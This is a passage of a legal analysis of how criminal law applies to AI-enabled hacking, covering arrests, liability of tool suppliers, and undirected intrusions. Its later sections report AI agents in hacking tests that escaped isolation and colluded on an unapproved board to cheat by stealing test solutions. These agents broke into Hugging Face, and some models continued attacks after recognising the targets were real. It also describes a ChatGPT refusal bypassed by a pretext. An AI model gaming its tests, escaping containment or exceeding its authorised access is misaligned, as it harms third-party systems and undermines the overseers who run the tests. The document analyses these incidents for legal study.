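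Two more Japanese cases became public in July 2026. In one, Tokyo police arrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of exploiting a flaw to cancel about 46,800 accounts on a video streaming service (Tuoi Tre News' *Japanese boy arrested for booting users off streaming service* (2026)). He allegedly used ChatGPT to build the software for the attack. The charge is obstruction of business, according to IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026). In the other, police arrested an 18-year-old over an attack on an internet café chain's app. The Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (2026) reports that it affected 7.24 million users.

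In the largest of these cases, police in Seoul announced in October 2026 that they had caught seven people suspected of stealing 8.2 million pieces of personal data from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals and private academies. They had already sent the alleged ringleader, aged 32, to prosecutors. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) in total. The alleged ringleader is accused of extortion, attempted extortion and violating South Korea's network law, none of which depends on the use of AI.

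He already had some experience, having carried out simulated attacks for a security company between 2019 and 2022. But he seems to have broken into companies much faster once he started using AI agents. According to 何, he got into 60 companies in the 44 days from 31 August. The group had entered about 30 organisations in the previous twelve months, so the rate rose roughly sixteenfold. AI may not explain the whole increase, because he could also have worked more hours or chosen easier targets.

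Executive Order 14409 told the US Justice Department to prioritise AI-enabled hacking, but a prominent AI prosecution since then is for fraud. In November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against three men accused of using AI to impersonate chief executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million (ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026)). They allegedly tricked employees into sending the money, so they had no need to break in. The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and related conspiracies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

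Most of these people are still only suspects, but the cases support the view that existing offences are broad enough. Authorities in three countries found charges for very different uses of AI without needing a new statute. The suspects may not be typical, though, because teenagers and people who live within reach of the police investigating them are easier to arrest than professionals abroad.

### Reported crimes and arrests

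The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT's release, the think tank Third Way estimated that only about three in every 1,000 reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. Most offenders were escaping arrest well before AI could help them, so a low arrest rate is not evidence that AI poses a special problem for hacking law.

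Such ratios are also rough. The complaints include romance scams, fake investments and many other frauds, and only 3,156 of the 2024 complaints were about ransomware. A count of CFAA convictions would leave out hackers whom prosecutors charged with wire fraud instead. Arrests often come years after the crime, so dividing one year's arrests by the same year's complaints compares different sets of offences.

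Many victims never report attacks, so the true rate is lower than the reported one. When Seoul police announced the arrests, only 15 of the roughly 90 organisations had reported damage, according to 何. Ransomware payments are also hard to count. Ramaswamy cites two figures for 2021, $766 million from a private firm and $1.2 billion from the US government.

One arrest can solve many crimes. If each break-in carried an independent 0.3% chance of arrest, a hacker who committed 90 would have about a 24% chance of being caught. AI that lets a hacker attack more victims may therefore increase his risk of arrest, even if most of his victims never see one. This wouldn't hold if attacks grew so fast that the police had less time to investigate each one.

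The ratio also does not measure deterrence, since nobody counts the people who decided not to hack. Harm can fall without more arrests. Ramaswamy reports that ransomware payments fell to $457 million in 2022, by the private firm's count, because more victims refused to pay.

The figures show that arrests are rare even when the law makes an act an offence. This casts serious doubt on the premise that existing police forces and courts can deal with AI-enabled attacks, but it is not in itself a reason for a rule about AI.

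### Offenders abroad

Some foreign hackers do end up in court. Police in Rome arrested Volkov, a Russian who sold other criminals access to company networks, and Italy extradited him to the United States, where he pleaded guilty (US Department of Justice). The three men in the AI impersonation case were arrested in Spain and Britain, and the United States has requested their extradition. An indictment can therefore be useful even if the suspect is out of reach when prosecutors file it, because he may later travel to a country that will extradite him.

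A hacker cannot be extradited until someone identifies him. Attackers used Claude Code and an OpenAI model to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. At the end of that period, nobody had publicly attributed the attack to any person, group or country (Tech Brew (2026)).

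South Korea had a similar problem in October 2026, when suspected AI-driven attacks affected 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Police traced 28 internet addresses, but the attacker had used most of them to hide. The security company CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Its best clue was that the attacker had asked Claude Code to draft a CV for a security researcher in Guangdong (Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). He first entered a date of birth that would make him 19, then gave his age as 26, so the details may be false.

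Inexperienced hackers may be easier to trace. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) describes one who breached 14 companies with the help of AI agents but left "a few gaping holes in his work". A hacker can get the skill to break in from an agent and still not know how to cover his tracks. This may not help the police for long, since a better agent could presumably help him cover his tracks too.

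State-backed groups are the hardest to prosecute. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in November. After its own investigation, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to the company. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

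The theft was almost certainly a crime. Unauthorised access to steal something of value fits (a)(2) and (a)(4) of the CFAA, and sections 1 and 2 of the British Act would apply if the case had a sufficient link to Britain. The thieves would be personally liable if a court could try them, but North Korea is very unlikely to hand over people who steal for it. The Justice Department charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, in 2018 over earlier attacks, including the one on Sony Pictures, and has not yet tried him.

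Authorities can sometimes recover stolen money without catching the thief. After a gang attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company paid a ransom of more than $4 million, and the FBI recovered about $2.3 million of it. Recovering money helps victims and makes the crime less profitable. Seizures do much less against spies, because information can't be taken back once a foreign government has read it.

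### Whether an AI-specific rule would reach them

Opponents of new rules can fairly reply that North Korean thieves already ignore laws that could send them to prison for decades, and would ignore an AI law too. A new offence of hacking with AI would add another charge to an indictment that nobody can serve on them, and longer sentences would not deter them either.

But a rule can apply to someone other than the hacker. When regulators can't reach an attacker, they often turn to someone they can reach. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million against the company for problems in managing its control room. South Korean lawmakers summoned the heads of five large banks to answer questions about security after the October attacks. An AI-specific rule could similarly put duties on the developer whose model the attacker uses.

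Anthropic's response to the espionage campaign shows why this might help. Over ten days the company mapped the operation, banned the accounts it found, warned affected organisations and worked with authorities. It could cut off those accounts without knowing the spies' names or having them arrested. In the extortion case it also banned accounts, began developing new detection methods and shared technical information with partners, though the CFAA did not require any of these steps in either case.

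Anthropic detected both operations only after the attackers had got into some of their targets. In Mexico, Anthropic banned accounts and OpenAI said it had blocked attempts to break its rules, but the campaign still lasted about two and a half months. A legal duty might make developers look harder for misuse, but it wouldn't by itself make malicious requests easy to recognise, because real security testers ask for much the same help as the attackers who pretended to be testers. Refusing all such requests would leave more flaws for criminals to find.

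Requiring developers to monitor their customers would probably not have prevented the Binance theft either. According to Segal, the thieves hijacked a tool belonging to the victim, so the developer would have been monitoring a legitimate customer. Regulation to improve Binance's security seems more promising.

Attackers can also switch models. Cost may not be much of an obstacle. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites. The headline gives the cost as $50. If an attacker runs a downloaded model on his own computer, its developer can't see what he is doing or close his account.

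The attack on the South Korean banks used both Chinese and American models. CrowdStrike found that the attacker relied mainly on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. He also ran Grok, an American model, and a model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, through Claude Code. An American duty to detect misuse might have covered Grok and perhaps Claude Code, but not the DeepSeek model. Whether such a duty is worthwhile depends largely on how much weaker an attacker becomes when he loses access to American models, and for how long. If Chinese models are only six months behind at hacking, as one presidential adviser suggested, the duty would mainly give defenders six months to fix their systems.

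## Liability for supplying AI that others use to attack

When police can't reach an attacker, prosecutors may still be able to charge whoever supplied the tools. With AI, that could be someone who sells a chatbot to criminals, a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model, or a company that publishes model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. Existing law covers the seller of a criminal chatbot well, but it rarely covers the developer or the publisher, because their products have both lawful and criminal uses.

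### What the supply offences require

The broadest of these laws is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which applies to anyone who supplies an "article" either intending that someone use it for hacking or believing that someone is likely to. The section counts data as an article. The Act doesn't define "likely".

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention is narrower. It covers passwords and access codes, but it covers programs only if they are designed or adapted "primarily" for computer crime. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters feared that if the offence covered only tools made exclusively for crime, prosecutors could hardly ever prove it. But if it covered every tool, guilt would depend on intent alone. They settled on "primarily" and expected it to exclude most dual-use tools. The supplier must also specifically intend the criminal use.

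The European Union's *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) uses almost the same wording in Article 7. Its preamble explains that a program made for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a company's security, may also be particularly suitable for an attack. The directive requires direct intent to protect the makers of such programs.

The CFAA has no general offence of supplying hacking programs, so American prosecutors have to rely mainly on aiding and abetting or conspiracy.

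| Law | What the person supplies | Mental element | Must an attack follow? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 3A(1), UK | Any article, including a program or data | Intent that someone use it for a hacking offence | No |
| Section 3A(2), UK | Any article, including a program or data | Belief that someone is likely to use it for a hacking offence | No |
| Article 6, Budapest Convention, and Article 7, EU directive | A program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, or a password | Intent that someone use it for such a crime | No |
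| Aiding and abetting, US | Any real help | Intent to help the crime succeed | Yes, or at least a criminal attempt |
| Conspiracy, US | Nothing in particular | Agreement to commit the crime | No |

A case from May 2026 shows how the American approach works, though it does not involve AI. Canadian police arrested Jacob Butler over Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices. The headline of The Hacker News' *Kimwolf DDoS Botnet Operator Arrested in Canada Over DDoS-for-Hire Attacks* (2026) refers to attacks "for hire", in which customers pay to have a target flooded with traffic. According to Krebs on Security's *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada* (2026), the United States charged Butler with one count of aiding and abetting computer intrusion, which carries up to ten years in prison. The Canadian charges include possessing a device for unauthorised use of a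 computer, which is an offence regardless of what any customer did.

### Chatbots sold for crime

WormGPT and Xanthorox are AI tools that their sellers market to criminals. Rapid7, a security company, found in 2026 that subscriptions were increasingly common in this market, though prices were volatile and much of the advertising was hype.

A seller who advertises a chatbot for writing ransomware gives prosecutors good evidence of its purpose and his intent. In Britain he commits the section 3A offence as soon as he offers it for sale, whether or not anyone uses it. He might argue that he supplies no "article", since customers only send requests to a program on his server. That argument would probably fail, because section 3A(1) also covers making or adapting a program with criminal intent. The Budapest Convention covers "making available" a program, which the explanatory report defines as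 placing it online for others to use.

Some sellers don't have their own model. Rapid7 found that free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services were often the default at the cheap end of the market. If a seller adds hidden instructions to another company's model so that it will help with hacking, a prosecutor could argue that he adapted the model for crime, even though he didn't design it. If he sells only stolen logins, the rules on passwords apply. Countries that join the Budapest Convention can opt out of much of Article 6, but they must at least criminalise selling or distributing passwords and access codes. The CFAA's password-trafficking offence, (a)(6), also applies if the seller intends to defraud.

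If the seller of a hacking chatbot knows it doesn't work, he can hardly intend anyone to hack with it. His victims are his customers, and prosecutors could charge him with defrauding them.

The maximum sentence under section 3A is two years. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider other offences, and supplying an article for use in fraud carries up to ten years, so someone who sells a chatbot for writing phishing emails could face a much longer sentence. Actual sentences may be much lower. A teenager named Mudd wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic, used it himself and sold it to others, who carried out 1.7 million attacks with it. The Court of Appeal reduced his sentence from two years to 21 months. He was autistic and was between 16 and 18 when he committed the offences, so an adult who sold a criminal chatbot could probably expect a longer sentence.

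### General-purpose models behind a paid service

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't design their models primarily for crime, so Article 6 of the Convention and Article 7 of the directive don't apply to them, even if their executives know about misuse. The explanatory report adds that a service provider without criminal intent doesn't have to monitor content to avoid liability for aiding a crime. A company also isn't liable merely because a customer commits a crime on its system.

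Section 3A has no "primarily" test, so the answer in Britain depends on what "likely" means. Suppose a developer has a million customers and one in 100,000 will use the model to break into a computer. The developer can expect about ten customers to do so, which makes it almost certain that at least one will, although the chance that any particular customer will is only 0.001%. The developer seems to commit an offence by selling the model if the test is whether any customer is likely to misuse it, but not if the test applies to each sale separately.

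The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance supports the narrower reading. It directs prosecutors to consider whether the article is on wide commercial sale through legitimate channels, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes and whether it has a large installed base. All three factors favour the supplier of a popular AI model. But Parliament did not put them in the Act, so they guide prosecutors but do not give defendants a defence.

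A prosecutor could instead treat a malicious script that the model writes as the article, since the Act covers any program or data. Usually, though, no employee of the developer knows the script exists, so the prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company believed a customer was likely to hack with it.

If a developer's staff find that a customer is using its AI to break into hospitals but keep serving that customer, they are supplying a tool to someone they believe is likely to commit an offence with it. British law therefore gives developers a strong reason to cut off known hackers, though it doesn't require them to look for hackers.

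### What American law counts as help

American law is more lenient toward suppliers. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on a Turkish nightclub sued Twitter and other social-media companies for aiding and abetting the attack. The Court treated aiding and abetting as having three elements. Someone must commit a wrongful act, the helper must be generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and the helper must knowingly and substantially assist the wrongful act.

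The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters were using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had not done enough to remove them. The Court unanimously held that this did not amount to aiding and abetting, which requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". It noted that people who simply deliver mail that happens to help criminals are not aiding and abetting them.

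*Taamneh* was a civil case under a terrorism statute, but the U.S. Supreme Court has since used it to explain the criminal law of aiding and abetting. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued seven gun manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers for drug cartels. As in *Taamneh*, the Court ruled unanimously against the plaintiff. According to the official summary, failing to prevent a crime will rarely count as aiding it unless another law imposes a duty to act. Kagan wrote for the Court that merchants are not liable for every criminal misuse of their goods, even if they know that "in some fraction of cases misuse ..." (quoted in Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico’s Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable*, 2025).

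The same summary contrasts these cases with *Direct Sales*, in which the Court held that a mail-order pharmacy could be convicted over a doctor's illegal sales of narcotics. Each month the pharmacy sold him 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets, which contained at least 25 times as much morphine as the 400 quarter-grain tablets a typical doctor bought in a year. The pharmacy offered him special discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and carried on after law enforcement warned it.

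A developer that sells the same subscription to everyone looks much more like Twitter than like the pharmacy. It might resemble the pharmacy if it found a gang using its model for break-ins and offered the gang a discount for heavier use. If it merely kept the gang's account open, the result would be uncertain. According to the summary of *Smith & Wesson*, it is doubtful that supplying known rogue dealers, "without more", could ever be aiding and abetting. But Mexico didn't identify any particular dealers or illegal sales, whereas a developer might be able to tell from its logs who the victim was and how the gang got in. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the developer wanted the break-in to succeed, and a company that keeps a customer for the subscription fee may not care whether it does.

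Conspiracy is no easier to prove, because it requires an agreement to commit a crime. An ordinary subscription isn't such an agreement, even if the seller suspects that the customer will use the AI to attack someone.

A recent copyright ruling also protects suppliers of general-purpose services. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that knowing about subscribers' copyright infringement did not by itself make Cox, an internet provider, liable for it. Under the new test, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or "sold a service tailored to infringement". Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* suggests the ruling could affect generative AI services. The decision doesn't govern hacking cases, but "tailored"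 is close to the Budapest Convention's "designed or adapted primarily". A chatbot built for crime would meet both standards, unlike a general-purpose model, which would meet neither.

### Downloadable weights

Model weights are data, so they fall within section 3A's definition of an article, and posting them online fairly clearly counts as supplying them. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service asks whether the supplier gave the article only to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Open posting counts against a publisher of weights. The Crown Prosecution Service also asks about legitimate use, which helps the publisher because most people who download a general-purpose model have no interest in hacking.

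A publisher can't watch people use a model they have downloaded, so it is harder to prove that the publisher believed a particular person would hack with it, or intended to help that person. These publishers, who have the least control over misuse of any supplier, are therefore among the least likely to be liable for it.

The publisher may also be several steps away from the attack. Rapid7 reports that some expensive criminal chatbot services claim to run models themselves. If one of them uses published weights, the publisher has supplied the service, which has supplied the hacker. In *Smith & Wesson*, the manufacturers sold to distributors, who sold to the dealers, and that distance was one reason Mexico's case failed.

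Someone who modifies the weights is easier to charge. A person who retrains a model on stolen passwords and malicious code, then offers it on a criminal forum, has adapted it for crime under both section 3A and the Budapest Convention. It would be harder to convict someone who only removes the model's tendency to refuse requests, because the modified model will help both criminals and security testers whose legitimate requests the original refused. The Convention's explanatory report expressly excludes tools created for authorised testing from the offence.

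### A paper that finds EU law incomplete

In *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, published in *Technology and Regulation*, Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025) conclude that neither EU cybercrime law nor the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, directly addresses criminal misuse of generative AI. They accept that a cyberattack is a crime whatever technology the attacker uses, but they are mainly concerned with the companies that provide the AI.

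They doubt that most EU countries could treat a provider as a user's accomplice. One reason is a doctrine of "neutral" conduct, under which providing a standard professional service doesn't make someone an accomplice merely because a customer uses it for a crime. The other is that providers usually lack the required mental element. On their reading of the Budapest Convention and the directive, a provider is punishable only if it acts intentionally and develops the AI primarily for committing crimes.

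Fiorinelli and Zucca's own tests suggest that providers can foresee some misuse of their services, although their paper says that providers can't know or even foresee how people might use them. In May 2024 they asked ChatGPT for an email to use in a social-engineering attack, and it refused. They then posed as a hospital doctor who wanted an example of a phishing email in order to recognise one, and ChatGPT wrote it. A developer can easily foresee that criminals will try the same trick. It usually can't foresee which customer will do so or whom that customer will attack, and criminal liability depends largely on that more specific knowledge.

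The claim about the AI Act also needs some qualification. As the paper itself explains, the Act's preamble lists intentional misuse among the risks of general-purpose models, and the Act requires providers to take preventive measures. However, the Act does not create a criminal offence for a provider whose customer hacks someone.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services make providers responsible as producers of online content. Providers that discover illegal activity by users must act, for example by warning them, limiting what they can do or closing their accounts, and must keep records and report the activity. Fiorinelli and Zucca think these rules could expose providers to criminal liability in more cases than European law does, although providers have no duty to monitor users in advance.

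They would limit criminal liability in Europe to complicit providers rather than extend it in this way, and would use regulation to make other providers assess and reduce the risk of misuse. Banks already have comparable duties to prevent money laundering.

### A gap or a deliberate protection

The supply offences arguably leave a serious gap. In most of the countries discussed here, a developer can legally sell a model that is very good at breaking into computers, even if it expects some customers to misuse the model and does nothing to find them. This matters more for AI than for older hacking tools, because a developer that runs a paid model can often see requests and refuse them, while someone who publishes a network scanner can't watch people use it.

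The other reading is that legislators meant to protect people who make dual-use tools. The evidence for this is strong, since the Convention's drafters considered covering every tool and rejected the idea. Punishing suppliers for every foreseeable misuse would also leave security testers with fewer tools. British security professionals think even the present law gives them too little protection. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants Parliament to reform the Computer Misuse Act, argued in *Updated prosecutorial guidance ‘does not provide certainty’* (2020) that only a change in the law could reassure researchers.

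The second reading better explains why the offences have these limits. But the drafters were deciding whom to punish as a criminal, so their decision doesn't show that developers should have no regulatory duty to limit misuse.

Section 3A also puts developers that monitor their customers at a legal disadvantage. A company that monitors may find a hacker and risk prosecution if it keeps serving him, while a company that never looks is less likely to form the belief that the offence requires. A legal duty to monitor would remove the advantage of not looking. In the United States, such a duty would also weaken the argument that a developer who ignored misuse had merely failed to act, though prosecutors would still have to prove that the developer intended to help.

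## When no person ordered the break-in: the problem of intent

A supplier can be an accomplice to hacking only if somebody hacks. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed undirected intrusions, in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. In both cases the company was testing how well its models could hack. A person who did what the agents did would almost certainly have committed a crime, but it is hard to find anyone at either company who had the mental element the offences require.

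### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, where an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the test's solutions, which they had inferred might be on Hugging Face's systems.

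METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated how the agents behaved. Greenblatt (2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions. Its timeline starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' route through other companies' systems, whereas OpenAI dates the break-in itself to 11–13 July.

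The agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud and messaging services, according to OpenAI's technical report. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, all apparently related to hacking tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the company's public models and datasets.

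OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, and it ran the test without the classifiers that block dangerous activity in its public products. It says it did this to measure the models' full abilities (OpenAI, 2026). It also wasn't using the monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

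OpenAI's technical report also lists several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet. Around this time an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator-level control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
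| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

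Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from its own AI tools and reported it to law enforcement. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's report, the company's own alert came first. In both accounts, the agents had been reaching the internet for well over a week before anyone at OpenAI connected them to the break-in.

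### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a Claude model broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had given the models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the models with internet access.

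Four of the six runs affected the same company, whose website had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but carried on.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

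Anthropic had run the models without its usual classifiers and misuse monitoring, though they kept their safety training. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day and sent notice to the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Meta has also reported that one of its models hacked another company during a security test, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

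### The American offence, element by element

The CFAA offence that comes closest is § 1030(a)(2), which covers getting in without permission and obtaining information.

| Element of § 1030(a)(2) | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A protected computer | Yes | Yes |
| No authorisation | Yes. The agents used other people's credentials and unknown software flaws | Yes. The models exploited weak passwords and other basic flaws |
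| Information obtained | Datasets, source code and credentials | Credentials and live data |
| Access by a person | Arguable, since OpenAI was running the agents | Arguable, since Anthropic and its partner were running the models |
| Intent to gain that access | No sign that anyone at OpenAI had it | No sign that anyone at Anthropic had it |

The Act defines "person" to include companies, so OpenAI could in principle be the intruder. In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered a similar problem in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, which makes an agent that shops on Amazon for its users. The court held that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The court also described the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted by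 EFF, which had argued for that result.

The ruling protects developers whose customers direct the agent. It gives less protection to a developer that runs its own agents, because that developer is also the user. But Perplexity's users wanted the agent to visit Amazon, and the court was deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win. It did not have to decide whether people count as accessing a computer when their agent enters it and they never meant it to.

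Intent is the harder element. The agents were plainly trying to get in, and one of them described the attack on Hugging Face in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". If an employee had written that during a break-in, it would be strong evidence against him. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* cites a paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions rather than by metaphysics. A court that accepted this might find that a model had intent, but it would still have no person to convict. If the agent is only a tool, its goals do not automatically count as its owner's intent.

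The other CFAA offences raise the same problem. Nobody at either company seems to have meant to defraud anyone. Paragraph (a)(5)(A), on sending harmful code, seems close to covering what Mythos 5 did with its package, but no person meant the package to cause damage.

### Whether recklessness is enough

Some lawyers think the Act already addresses this problem through § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a prosecutor could argue a company recklessly disregards a known risk when it turns off a model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws and leaves it some connection to the outside world.

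That argument may well prove that OpenAI was reckless about whether its agents would get into someone's network, but OpenAI did not intend them to, and the paragraph requires intentional access. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". Congress wrote it for people like an intruder who deliberately enters a hospital's network to look around and carelessly crashes a server.

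Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court allowed a CFAA claim over a remote software update that accidentally damaged a car's system. Porsche meant to access the cars and only the damage was unintended, so the case doesn't help with an intrusion that nobody intended.

Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. According to the Tech Policy Lab, he thinks a company would have to be at least reckless, by which he means that it was "substantially certain the crime would occur" and went ahead anyway. Most lawyers would call that knowledge, so his test is stricter than recklessness and closer to what the CFAA requires for access.

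It is also uncertain whether OpenAI was reckless in the ordinary sense. Above the Law compares the test to a car maker's crash test in which engineers deliberately remove the brakes, and notes that OpenAI tried to keep its models contained. That is a reasonable defence of testing without safeguards. But Above the Law wrote this just after the first disclosure, before OpenAI published its earlier warnings. A jury might be less sympathetic if it learned that tests had resumed two days after responders found agents in control of an internal service.

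Executive Order 14409 created no new offence, so Ballard Spahr's alert goes too far in suggesting that the order helps create criminal exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago".

### The comparison with the Morris worm

Security expert Bruce Schneier asks on his blog why the government isn't charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the lab.

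In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to show that network security was poor, and he tried to keep the worm from slowing the machines it entered. But he misjudged how often it would copy itself, and computers at universities and military sites crashed. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

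On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court disagreed, holding that "intentionally" in the Act as it then stood applied to the access and not to the damage. The access was plainly intentional, because Morris had designed the worm to enter computers he had no permission to use, by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords.

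Morris's worm did more harm than he wanted, but it went where he meant it to go. OpenAI's agents differed in the way Schneier asks about, because they went where OpenAI had tried to stop them from going. The Morris case therefore helps a prosecutor who can't prove that a developer intended damage, but not one who can't prove that the developer intended a break-in.

Cohen and colleagues rely on *Morris* because the worm spread without further direction from its creator. They are right that losing control of a program is no defence for someone who released it to break into computers. A developer that told an agent to get into any system it could find would be in the same position as Morris, even if the agent then acted unexpectedly.

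A prosecutor might argue more narrowly that OpenAI did want its agents to hack something, and that an intruder doesn't have to know whose computer he is entering. But OpenAI wanted them to attack software it had set up for the test, and a company can authorise attacks on its own systems. Anthropic told Claude to break into a company that did not exist. Both companies are more like a man whose locksmith was hired to open his front door but opened the neighbour's.

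### Wilful blindness

Alston & Bird suggests that prosecutors might turn to wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that the defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. In that case, a company copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

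Leaving a monitor off does not meet these conditions unless somebody did so to avoid finding out what was happening. OpenAI said it removed safeguards to measure what its models could do, which is close to the opposite of avoiding knowledge. The case for meeting the conditions would be stronger if an executive heard that agents were probably breaking into other companies and told staff not to read the logs.

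Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but § 1030(a)(2) requires intent. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in that offence in 1986 because it did not want to punish people who stumbled into someone else's files. The Senate committee explained in its report that an intentional act had to be the person's "conscious objective". Wilful blindness could matter more under the fraud offence, which requires knowing rather than intentional access, but the prosecutor would also have to prove intent to defraud.

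### What a company knows and intends

Courts treat what employees know and intend as the company's own knowledge and intent. In American federal law, a company is generally guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some courts have also added together what different employees knew, so a company can "know" something that no single employee did. Courts have been much less willing to combine different employees' states of mind to establish intent.

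A prosecutor could combine what different OpenAI employees knew, according to the company's account. One team saw agents reaching the internet in late May. On-call staff knew in June that agents under test were probing OpenAI's network, and responders knew in early July that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI says that the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Between them, employees knew that the agents could get out and would attack systems in pursuit of a task, but this does not show that anyone intended the agents to enter Hugging Face.

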